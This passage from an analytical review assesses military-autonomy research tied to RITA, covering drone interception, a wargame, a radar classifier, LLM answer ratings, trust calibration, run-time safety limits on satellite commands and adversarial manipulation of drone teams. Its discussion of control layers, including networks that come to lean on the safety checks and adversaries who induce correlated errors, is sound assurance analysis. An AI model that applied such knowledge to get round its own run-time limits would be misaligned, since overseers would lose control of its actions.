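The team scenario is more interesting, partly because the speed problem may not apply. Akinmolayan and colleagues list a top speed of 9 meters per second for pursuers and 11 for evaders, which can also turn more than three times as fast. Four pursuers guard two stations against three evaders. The pursuers have radar, batteries and a radio link, and hand-written rules switch them between guarding, intercepting, returning and recharging.

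Both sides learned through self-play, taking turns to train against opponents with a fixed policy, starting with the pursuers. Akinmolayan and colleagues describe an arms race in which the evaders learned to split up and the pursuers responded by covering zones. The evaders then sent decoys, and the pursuers began to go for whichever intruder was closest to a station. The researchers do not give measurements for these phases.

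The hybrid team kept every evader away from the stations in 78.5 percent of episodes, compared with 52.3 percent for the classical team. The paper reports that these results come from 100 episodes, but 100 episodes can only yield whole percentages if each counts once. This probably isn't a simple error, because the share of episodes in which an evader reached a station, 22 percent for the hybrid team and 48 percent for the classical team, matches the defense figures after rounding. There may have been more episodes than the paper states, or the figures may be averages over several batches.

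If there were about 100 episodes per team, the 26-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so luck in the test episodes is an unlikely explanation. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because two networks that start from different random weights can differ considerably in skill after identical training. Akinmolayan and colleagues report no results from repeated training runs, so the hybrid team may have been typical of the method or unusually good.

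Their claims about teamwork are weaker. They say the pursuers' division of labor emerged without explicit rewards for coordination, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the reward function penalized pursuers for leaving a station unguarded. They also assigned the evaders' leader and support roles at the start of each episode and gave evaders a bonus for sacrificing themselves as decoys. The drones still had to learn how to earn these rewards, which is an achievement, but the designers had already decided much of what good teamwork would look like.

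The hybrid team caught more of every kind of evader than the classical team, including 72 percent of leaders compared with 48 percent, and 82 percent of the supporting flankers compared with 54.5 percent. The higher capture rate for leaders is the evidence given that the hybrid team resists decoys. But both teams caught leaders about 0.88 times as often as flankers. If the hybrid team had learned to ignore decoys and go for the leader, its ratio should be higher.

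### Matched drones and a hovering target

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. The study came from the French company Thales and two French research groups, and has no apparent link to RITA. They used PPO to train a drone carrying a net to catch another drone with identical maneuvering ability, and to train the other drone to evade it. They then ran 10,000 simulated episodes for each pairing of pursuer and evader.

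One of their classical pursuers flies straight at the target (pure pursuit), and the other uses a version of the proportional navigation found in missiles. These are the catch rates in the larger of their two arenas, which measured 40 by 40 by 14 meters:

| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Evader with a fixed avoidance formula | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
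| Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned pursuer | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped against the hardest opponent, even with matched drones. Part of its advantage came from avoiding the walls, which the classical methods ignore. Against the learned evader, the pure-pursuit drone crashed in almost three quarters of episodes.

The learned pursuer usually failed to catch a hovering drone. Gavin and colleagues think it had overfitted to the evaders it faced in training, which were always trying to escape. It also had no memory, so it could not tell that its target had been hovering for several seconds. They add that agents trained only against the latest version of an opponent tend to forget how to handle earlier ones. An enemy who discovered the pursuer's trouble with hovering drones could escape by stopping, and deliberate manipulation of a whole team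 of agents could do more damage.

Akinmolayan and colleagues also trained each side against the latest version of the other. They say alternating keeps either team from overfitting to a static opponent, but they report no team tests against evaders with a different style. Their hybrid might help against such evaders, since the geometric heading points straight at a hovering drone. This could be the best reason to use a hybrid, and it would be easy to test in their existing simulation.

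Gavin and colleagues also tested their policy on hardware. A real pursuer chased a simulated evader for 28 seconds in an indoor arena, caught it seven times and did not crash. One short flight with a simulated target and a motion-capture system is limited evidence, but the interception work under RITA's contract has not yet been tested on hardware. Akinmolayan and colleagues leave sensor noise, false alarms and physical drones to future work.

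### Whether the blend is interpretable

Akinmolayan and colleagues argue that the hybrid is interpretable because every action splits into a classical part and a learned part, and that this matters where safety and accountability are essential. The split is real and could help an investigator see whether the geometry or the network caused the error after a bad interception.

However, the investigator could not tell why the network produced its heading. If the geometry pointed north and the network pointed east, the log would show a strong eastward influence, but not whether it reflected an expected turn, the need to avoid the boundary or a pattern carried over from training. The two parts are also not fully separate. The network receives the classical heading as an input, so some of the "learned" part may come from the geometry.

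The classical share also shrinks during training. Akinmolayan and colleagues do not report the final value of $\omega$, so the trained pursuer may get most of its heading from the part that nobody can interpret. The classical part doesn't keep the drone safe either, because if one heading passed an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average could lead straight into it. A run-time safety limit, which blocks commands outside set bounds, would address that risk more directly.

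In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, a paper from the same symposium session, Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) trained a PPO policy to land a simulated spacecraft and then approximated it with readable if-then rules, which are one kind of evidence for interpretability. One rule is to thrust upward and correct to the right when the lander is high up and drifting left. Araballi and Mohan are at Syracuse University and Khan is at AFRL. The paper's only clear link to RITA is the symposium, which Khan helped organize.

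They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The rules matched the network's actions 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.1 percent for a decision tree, a more common kind of readable model. The rules therefore mispredict the network's action in almost a fifth of cases, which could be the ones an investigator cares about, but a user at least knows roughly how far to rely on them. Akinmolayan and colleagues give no comparable figure for the hybrid pursuer.

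### The capture-the-flag wargame

In *From Rules to Reasoning*, RITA staff members Straford, Reliford and Milligan (2026) built a wargame in which two teams of three drones compete on a grid 20 cells wide and 15 high. A team wins by carrying the enemy's flag back to its own base or by destroying all three enemy drones. If neither happens within 200 turns, the team with the higher score wins.

On each turn a drone can move one cell or attack a target up to two cells away. Four hits destroy it, and it cannot be repaired. Fifteen obstacles change places between games so that the drones cannot memorize a route. The drones see only part of the game, but two rules make it easier. Obstacles do not block attacks, and a valid attack always does the same damage.

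Straford and colleagues developed the players in three steps. They began with drones that follow fixed rules, which they say did badly when the terrain or the opponent's behavior changed. They then trained drones with PPO, including a version in which each drone learns independently. Finally, they added *long short-term memory*, a type of neural network that carries information from one moment to the next. A drone with memory can take account of an enemy that has just moved out of view, which Gavin and colleagues' pursuer could not do.

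According to Straford and colleagues, the drones with memory "consistently outperformed" the rule-based ones, capturing the flag more often, navigating better and surviving longer. This is plausible, but they report no win rates, survival rates or number of games, even though they promise "measurable gains" in the abstract. The number of games matters because a team evenly matched with its opponent would still win at least 12 games out of 20 about a quarter of the time. They also credit memory with substantial gains but give no scores for drones that learned without it.

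Straford and colleagues say that their reward structure encourages teamwork and completing the mission over pure aggression. A drone earns 5 points for each point of damage it does to an enemy, and each hit does 25 points of damage, so hitting an enemy earns 125 points. The penalty for friendly fire is 100 points. If it applies to each hit, a drone that hits one teammate for every enemy still gains points overall. The paper does not give the reward for capturing the flag, so readers cannot check whether it outweighs the reward for shooting. The rate of friendly fire would also have been worth reporting, given the worry about fratricide that RITA's Shannon Arnold voiced.

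The title's "reasoning" refers mostly to work that Straford and colleagues have not done yet. They propose agents that would form hypotheses about strategy, such as attacking early or defending the flag, then test them over many games and keep what works. These agents would judge strategies by win rate and survival, which the paper does not report for the existing drones. Straford and colleagues do call the system a "beta-level research platform" and list the lack of learning across games as a limitation. The paper is useful as a description of a test environment, but its evidence that the trained drones are better, let alone more trustworthy, consists of the researchers' impressions.

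### Reassigning tasks when a satellite fails

RITA's staff have also worked on teams that lose a member, so far using fixed rules instead of learning. *A Decentralized Framework for Resource-Constrained Task Redistribution* (Reid, Reliford and colleagues, 2026) models satellites as waiters in a restaurant. A waiter's limited memory represents a satellite's data storage, and firing a waiter represents losing a satellite. The paper has one AFRL co-author and cites RITA's contract. When a waiter leaves, the program pools that waiter's tasks, ranks all the remaining waiters, and gives them the tasks, favoring those with the most free memory. This method looks more centralized than the title suggests.

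In the one run that Reid and colleagues report, five waiters started with 100 tasks, and the team finished 66 after losing a member. It completed 34 of the 40 high-priority tasks, 14 of the 30 medium ones and 18 of the 30 low ones. The researchers did not run another method on the same tasks, so it is hard to say whether 66 is a good result.

They leave a comparison with reinforcement learning to future work, although Howard researchers had already tried it on a similar problem. El Alami and Rawat (2024) simulated failures among 24 GPS satellites in *Reinforcement Learning-enabled Satellite Constellation Reconfiguration and Retasking for Mission-Critical Applications*. PPO completed 48 percent of tasks, while a simple method that spreads work evenly completed 18 percent. Rawat was RITA's founding director, but the study's funding came from the Army and corporate gifts, not from RITA's contract.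 The 66 and 48 percent figures aren't comparable because the two simulations are too different.

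## Testing AI before operators rely on it

In its capabilities brief, the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) offers test, evaluation, validation and verification of autonomous systems. These four activities should show whether a system is fit for use before anyone depends on it. For example, a search drone might be required to turn for home when its battery falls to 25 percent. *Testing* means flying it, say, 40 times and recording the charge at which it turns back. *Verification* uses those records to check whether it always turned back at 25 percent. *Validation* checks whether the requirement meets the real need. If the trip home against a strong wind takes 35 percent of the battery, the drone could pass verification and still crash. *Evaluation* means judging from all the results when the drone is ready for use, for instance on calm days but not in storms.

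There is no public evidence that RITA has done all this for a system meant for use. The brief mentions "multiple flight/testing hours" but doesn't name the aircraft or give the number of hours or the results. It also lists "leveraging testing conducted by others" as a way to keep costs low. This can be sensible, but only if the others tested the same system in similar conditions.

### A radar classifier on easy and hard images

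*On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) comes closer to this kind of work than RITA's other staff papers. It is a four-page work in progress, with no funding statement, about software that identifies vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. Aircraft can collect these images at night and through cloud.

MSTAR is a public set of these images from the 1990s, covering ten types of vehicle and one reference object. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still use it, and that accuracy on it is close to 99 percent. Milligan thinks these scores overstate progress because the images are too easy. Each one shows a single vehicle in the center, against a plain background. A neural network could score well by relying on these regularities, and then fail when a vehicle is off to one side.

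Milligan trained a standard image-recognition network and reports 93 percent accuracy on MSTAR images kept back for testing. Accuracy was 41 percent on a second dataset, in which the vehicles were off-center and rotated.

On MSTAR, the network recognized every D7 bulldozer, but only 72 percent of the images it labeled as bulldozers showed one. If the test had equal numbers of each vehicle type, which fits the reported averages, about four fifths of the network's errors were other vehicles mislabeled as bulldozers. At least some of these must have been ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft guns. An operator would care much more about that mistake than about the average accuracy.

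The fall from 93 to 41 percent is harder to interpret. Milligan says the second test used the same trained network and the same types of target, but the first results cover seven types and the second cover ten. A network that learned seven labels cannot output an eighth, yet the second table shows it recognizing 60 percent of T72 tanks, which are absent from the first table. Milligan must therefore have retrained at least part of the network or used a different one. The extra types probably don't explain most of the fall, given how well other networks do on MSTAR, but the two figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison.

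It is also unclear where the second set of images came from. Milligan calls the set ATRNet-STAR and cites a 2020 technical report from AFRL, but the public dataset of that name was released in 2025 by Liu and colleagues from China's National University of Defense Technology, and it has 40 vehicle types. Milligan's ten types are the usual MSTAR ones, so the images could be altered MSTAR images, but Milligan doesn't say so. There is also a smaller error in the F1 score for the ZSU-23-4. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, so it can't be higher than both, but the paper gives an F1 of 0.47 with a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.46. The next row also has an F1 of 0.47, so this may be a copying mistake.

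Milligan attributes the fall in accuracy to the network learning shortcuts. To support this, Milligan examined how the network internally represented MSTAR vehicles seen from a narrow range of angles, and found that the vehicle types formed fairly distinct groups. This suggests that MSTAR is easy to classify, but Milligan did not repeat the analysis on the second dataset, so it cannot show what went wrong there. A more direct test, similar to one Milligan plans, would shift the MSTAR images by a few pixels at a time and record when accuracy drops.

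The paper's advice is to use MSTAR for building and debugging classifiers, but not for judging whether they are ready for the field. This seems right despite the problems with the numbers. Liu and colleagues tested 15 methods and found that those that had done well on older datasets struggled when the viewing angle or the scene changed. They were promoting a replacement for MSTAR, so they had some interest in this result, but it is what one would expect from such uniform images.

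### Convincing answers with no stated basis

A language model that advises an operator poses another problem, because a person has to interpret its answer. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues studied how such answers come across. They work at Howard University's Human-Centered AI Institute, and the Office of Naval Research funded the study, not RITA's Air Force contract. One co-author, Gloria Washington, is also a principal investigator for RITA, but the paper's direct link to RITA is the 2026 symposium.

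The researchers gave a language model scenarios such as deciding whether an approaching object is a ship, or whether to engage or withdraw when meeting an enemy vessel. They collected 240 answers, and an average of about three people rated each one from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Raters judged how a decision-maker would probably read the answer, not whether it was correct.

The table shows how much the raters agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

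| Quality | What raters judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | Whether the answer supports concrete action | 0.23 |
| Plausibility | Whether it seems plausible and coherent | 0.22 |
| Follow-up worthiness | Whether it invites further questions | 0.19 |
| Grounding transparency | Whether it gives sources, assumptions or other support | 0.13 |
| Comprehension support | Whether it helps the reader understand | 0.10 |
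| Uncertainty | Whether it communicates its limits | 0.04 |

These values are very low. Nias and colleagues point out that different people rated different answers, which makes alpha hard to interpret. They also calculated agreement between pairs of raters who had rated at least five of the same answers, and say it followed the same pattern. But uncertainty, which has the lowest alpha, has the second-highest pairwise agreement (0.60). With as few as five shared answers per pair, the pairwise figures may be mostly noise.

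Nias and colleagues argue that the raters' disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the answers, which would be a risk to users. That is possible, but vague rating instructions would produce the same disagreement. Giving the raters clearer definitions and more practice would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

Their main finding is that an answer can seem polished but have a weak basis. They averaged plausibility, comprehension support and actionability into a "surface quality" score and compared it with grounding transparency. The correlation was a moderate 0.54, although *Beyond Accuracy* (Watson, Yankey and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the same project, calls surface quality "only weakly predictive" of grounding. About 35 of the 240 answers (14.6 percent) scored high on surface quality and low on grounding.

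This figure does not measure the share of answers that are dangerous. Nias and colleagues do not give their cutoffs for "high" and "low". If they split both scores at the median, a correlation of 0.54 would by itself put roughly 16 percent of answers in that group. Disagreement among raters would also create some mismatches by chance. And an answer can be correct without giving its sources.

The study by Nias and colleagues can't show whether the model expressed uncertainty when it should have. Answers averaged only 2.2 out of 5 for communicating uncertainty, but a confident answer is fine when the facts are clear. Judging the model on this would require knowing how often its confident answers were wrong, and the researchers did not measure accuracy. They also did not name the model or report that any raters were military operators, though they say the study is not a comparison of models.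 Its practical contribution is a set of questions that testers could ask about an answer, once they have shown that different testers give similar ratings.

### Matching reliance to reliability

Researchers could test whether such answers mislead operators by showing them a mixture of right and wrong ones and recording which they act on. This would measure *calibrated trust*, RITA's aim that operators' reliance on a system should match its performance. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) write in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that people who trust a system too much use it where it does badly, while people who trust it too little give up a useful tool. The paper cites a pilot who said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch an automated system off. It also notes that people with a heavy workload may rely on automation they don't trust, so asking operators how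 much they trust a system is not enough.

An operator can have the right average level of trust in a system and still rely on it at the wrong times. In an invented example, a target-recognition system is right 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, each kind of weather occurs half the time, and an operator working alone is right 75 percent of the time in either. An operator who always accepts the system's answers will be right 75 percent of the time, as will one who never accepts them and one who accepts three quarters of them at random. An operator who accepts them only in clear weather will be right 82.5 percent of the time. That gain comes entirely from knowing when to rely on the system, so tests have to cover the conditions where it fails.

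Operators may have little chance to learn this during a mission. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity. An operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot check its answers one by one.

Hobbs and colleagues propose nine levels of trust readiness. At the first two, the system's designer finds its performance acceptable or understandable, and at the next two, a tester does. Operators first take part at level 5, in simulation, and later levels require real operating environments and conditions that are known to cause errors. None of the RITA-linked studies covered so far tested a system with operators, so none can have shown more than level 4. A weakness of the scale is that operators can accept and understand a system that doesn't deserve their trust. Hobbs and colleagues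 address this by rating technical readiness separately and treating high trust in an unready system as overconfidence.

In *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, Danda Rawat, RITA's founding director, and two Howard colleagues proposed a way to calibrate trust automatically. Their system would adjust how freely a machine can act based on its performance, the importance of the mission, and the operator's behavior and possibly heart rate. For example, people would check a search-and-rescue system less if it kept giving accurate results and more if it misclassified targets. The system would also make explanations simpler or more detailed depending on the operator's expertise and mental state.

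The researchers reviewed earlier literature and described a framework, but they didn't build or test any of it. They said it still needed development and validation in real settings. Funding came from the Army Research Laboratory, not through RITA's contract. Their work is the most detailed account by people associated with RITA of something like the "real-time trust estimates" in the 2025 brief, although RITA doesn't say that the two are connected.

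A test would also need to address a difficulty with the proposal. A system that had done well in clear weather would be given more freedom just as it flew into fog. In many missions, nobody finds out until later whether the machine was right, so its recent accuracy may not be available. The operator's comfort is available, but giving a machine more freedom because the operator is relaxed could make overtrust worse.

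### Safety limits on every command

AFRL has a separate program that depends less on the operator's judgment. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe three years of work on satellites that inspect other satellites. The program uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to steer the satellite. Separate software, called *run-time assurance*, checks each command before the satellite carries it out and changes any that are unsafe. RITA doesn't run this program, but Sean Phillips of AFRL worked on it and co-authored RITA's paper on reassigning satellite tasks.

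One version of the check works with a safety margin $h$, which is positive when the satellite is safe. Suppose that a satellite must stay at least 10 meters from the one it is inspecting, so $h$ is the distance minus 10. A simple rule is that the margin may shrink by no more than a tenth of its current size per second:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -0.1\,h$$

At 60 meters the margin is 50 meters, so the satellite may approach at up to 5 meters per second. At 20 meters the limit is 1 meter per second. If the network commands 3 meters per second, the check allows it at 60 meters but cuts it to 1 at 20 meters. The permitted speed falls to zero at the 10-meter line, so the satellite never crosses it. Real satellites command thrust instead of speed, which makes the calculation harder but doesn't change the idea. When there are several limits, the program looks for the command closest to the network's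 that satisfies all of them.

Hobbs and colleagues handled 14 such constraints at once, including limits on collisions, speed, temperature, battery charge, fuel and pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun. RITA and AFRL both describe autonomy as acting within "delegated and bounded authority", and here a computer enforces the bounds as numerical limits.

An explanation such as Rawal's graph of drone faults helps only if it is correct and someone understands it in time to act. A run-time limit doesn't depend on an explanation, and engineers can test it by sending it bad commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe a trial at Georgia Tech in which people steered a test platform with a joystick while the safety program kept the platform's simulated sensor out of a forbidden zone. They also flew the network and the safety checks on laboratory drones that imitated satellites, and ran them on processors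 suitable for spacecraft. The network and most versions of the checks took less than 2 milliseconds per command, fast enough for this use.

The guarantee covers only dangers that somebody has written down as limits, and it depends on accurate sensors and a good enough model of how the craft moves. It would not stop a classifier from mislabeling an anti-aircraft gun as a bulldozer, because that error can't be defined as a limit on speed or position. Operators can also change the limits or turn them off. Hobbs and colleagues found that networks trained with the safety program can come to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalizes them whenever the program intervenes.

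AFRL's program hasn't shown that operators' trust is calibrated either. Its interface lets operators set limits and is meant to show when and why the safety program intervened, but Hobbs and colleagues left a study with experienced spacecraft operators for future work. AFRL's work is therefore well ahead of RITA's published work on enforcing limits, but not obviously ahead on measuring trust.

### Adversaries who target the team

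Imani and Lan (2026) argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that even thorough testing may cover the wrong threat. Engineers usually check that a team of drones can tolerate noisy sensors, lost messages and broken parts. This assumes that the problems are more or less independent, so that the rest of the team can compensate, but an intelligent adversary would try to make them happen together.

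If each of four drones independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a situation, the chance that at least three are wrong at once is about 0.4 percent. If an adversary can make them all wrong together, that chance could be as high as 10 percent. Tests of single drones would miss the increase, because each drone's own error rate would still be 10 percent.

Imani and Lan add that a team can fail while every member works properly. For example, two drones might each have reason to believe the other is watching a sector, so neither does. They conclude that assurance should cover the team's behavior as well as each drone. An adversary that learns would also adapt to the defenses, so passing a fixed set of tests would be weaker evidence than it seems.

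This short position paper has no experiments, so it does not show how likely such manipulation is or how much damage it would do. It also gives no method for checking a team. But the general point seems correct, and it applies to AFRL's run-time limits too, since a limit on the distance between two craft works only if the reported positions are true. Imani is at Northeastern University and Lan at George Washington University. The National Science Foundation, the Navy, the Army and DARPA funded their work, and their only apparent link to RITA is the symposium.

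Research under RITA's contract answers a small part of the objection. In the interception study by Bowie State and AFRL researchers, the evaders learned to counter the pursuers, which is a harder test than random noise. However, the evaders could only fly differently and use decoys, not interfere with the pursuers' sensors or messages, which are Imani and Lan's main concern. In another symposium paper, *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, Fritzen, Forney and colleagues (2026) come closer with a planning method meant to help an agent avoid being deceived, but they call the work preliminary. Milligan's results suggest that RITA also has an easier problem to solve first, since a classifier can do badly even without an adversary when a vehicle is off-center.
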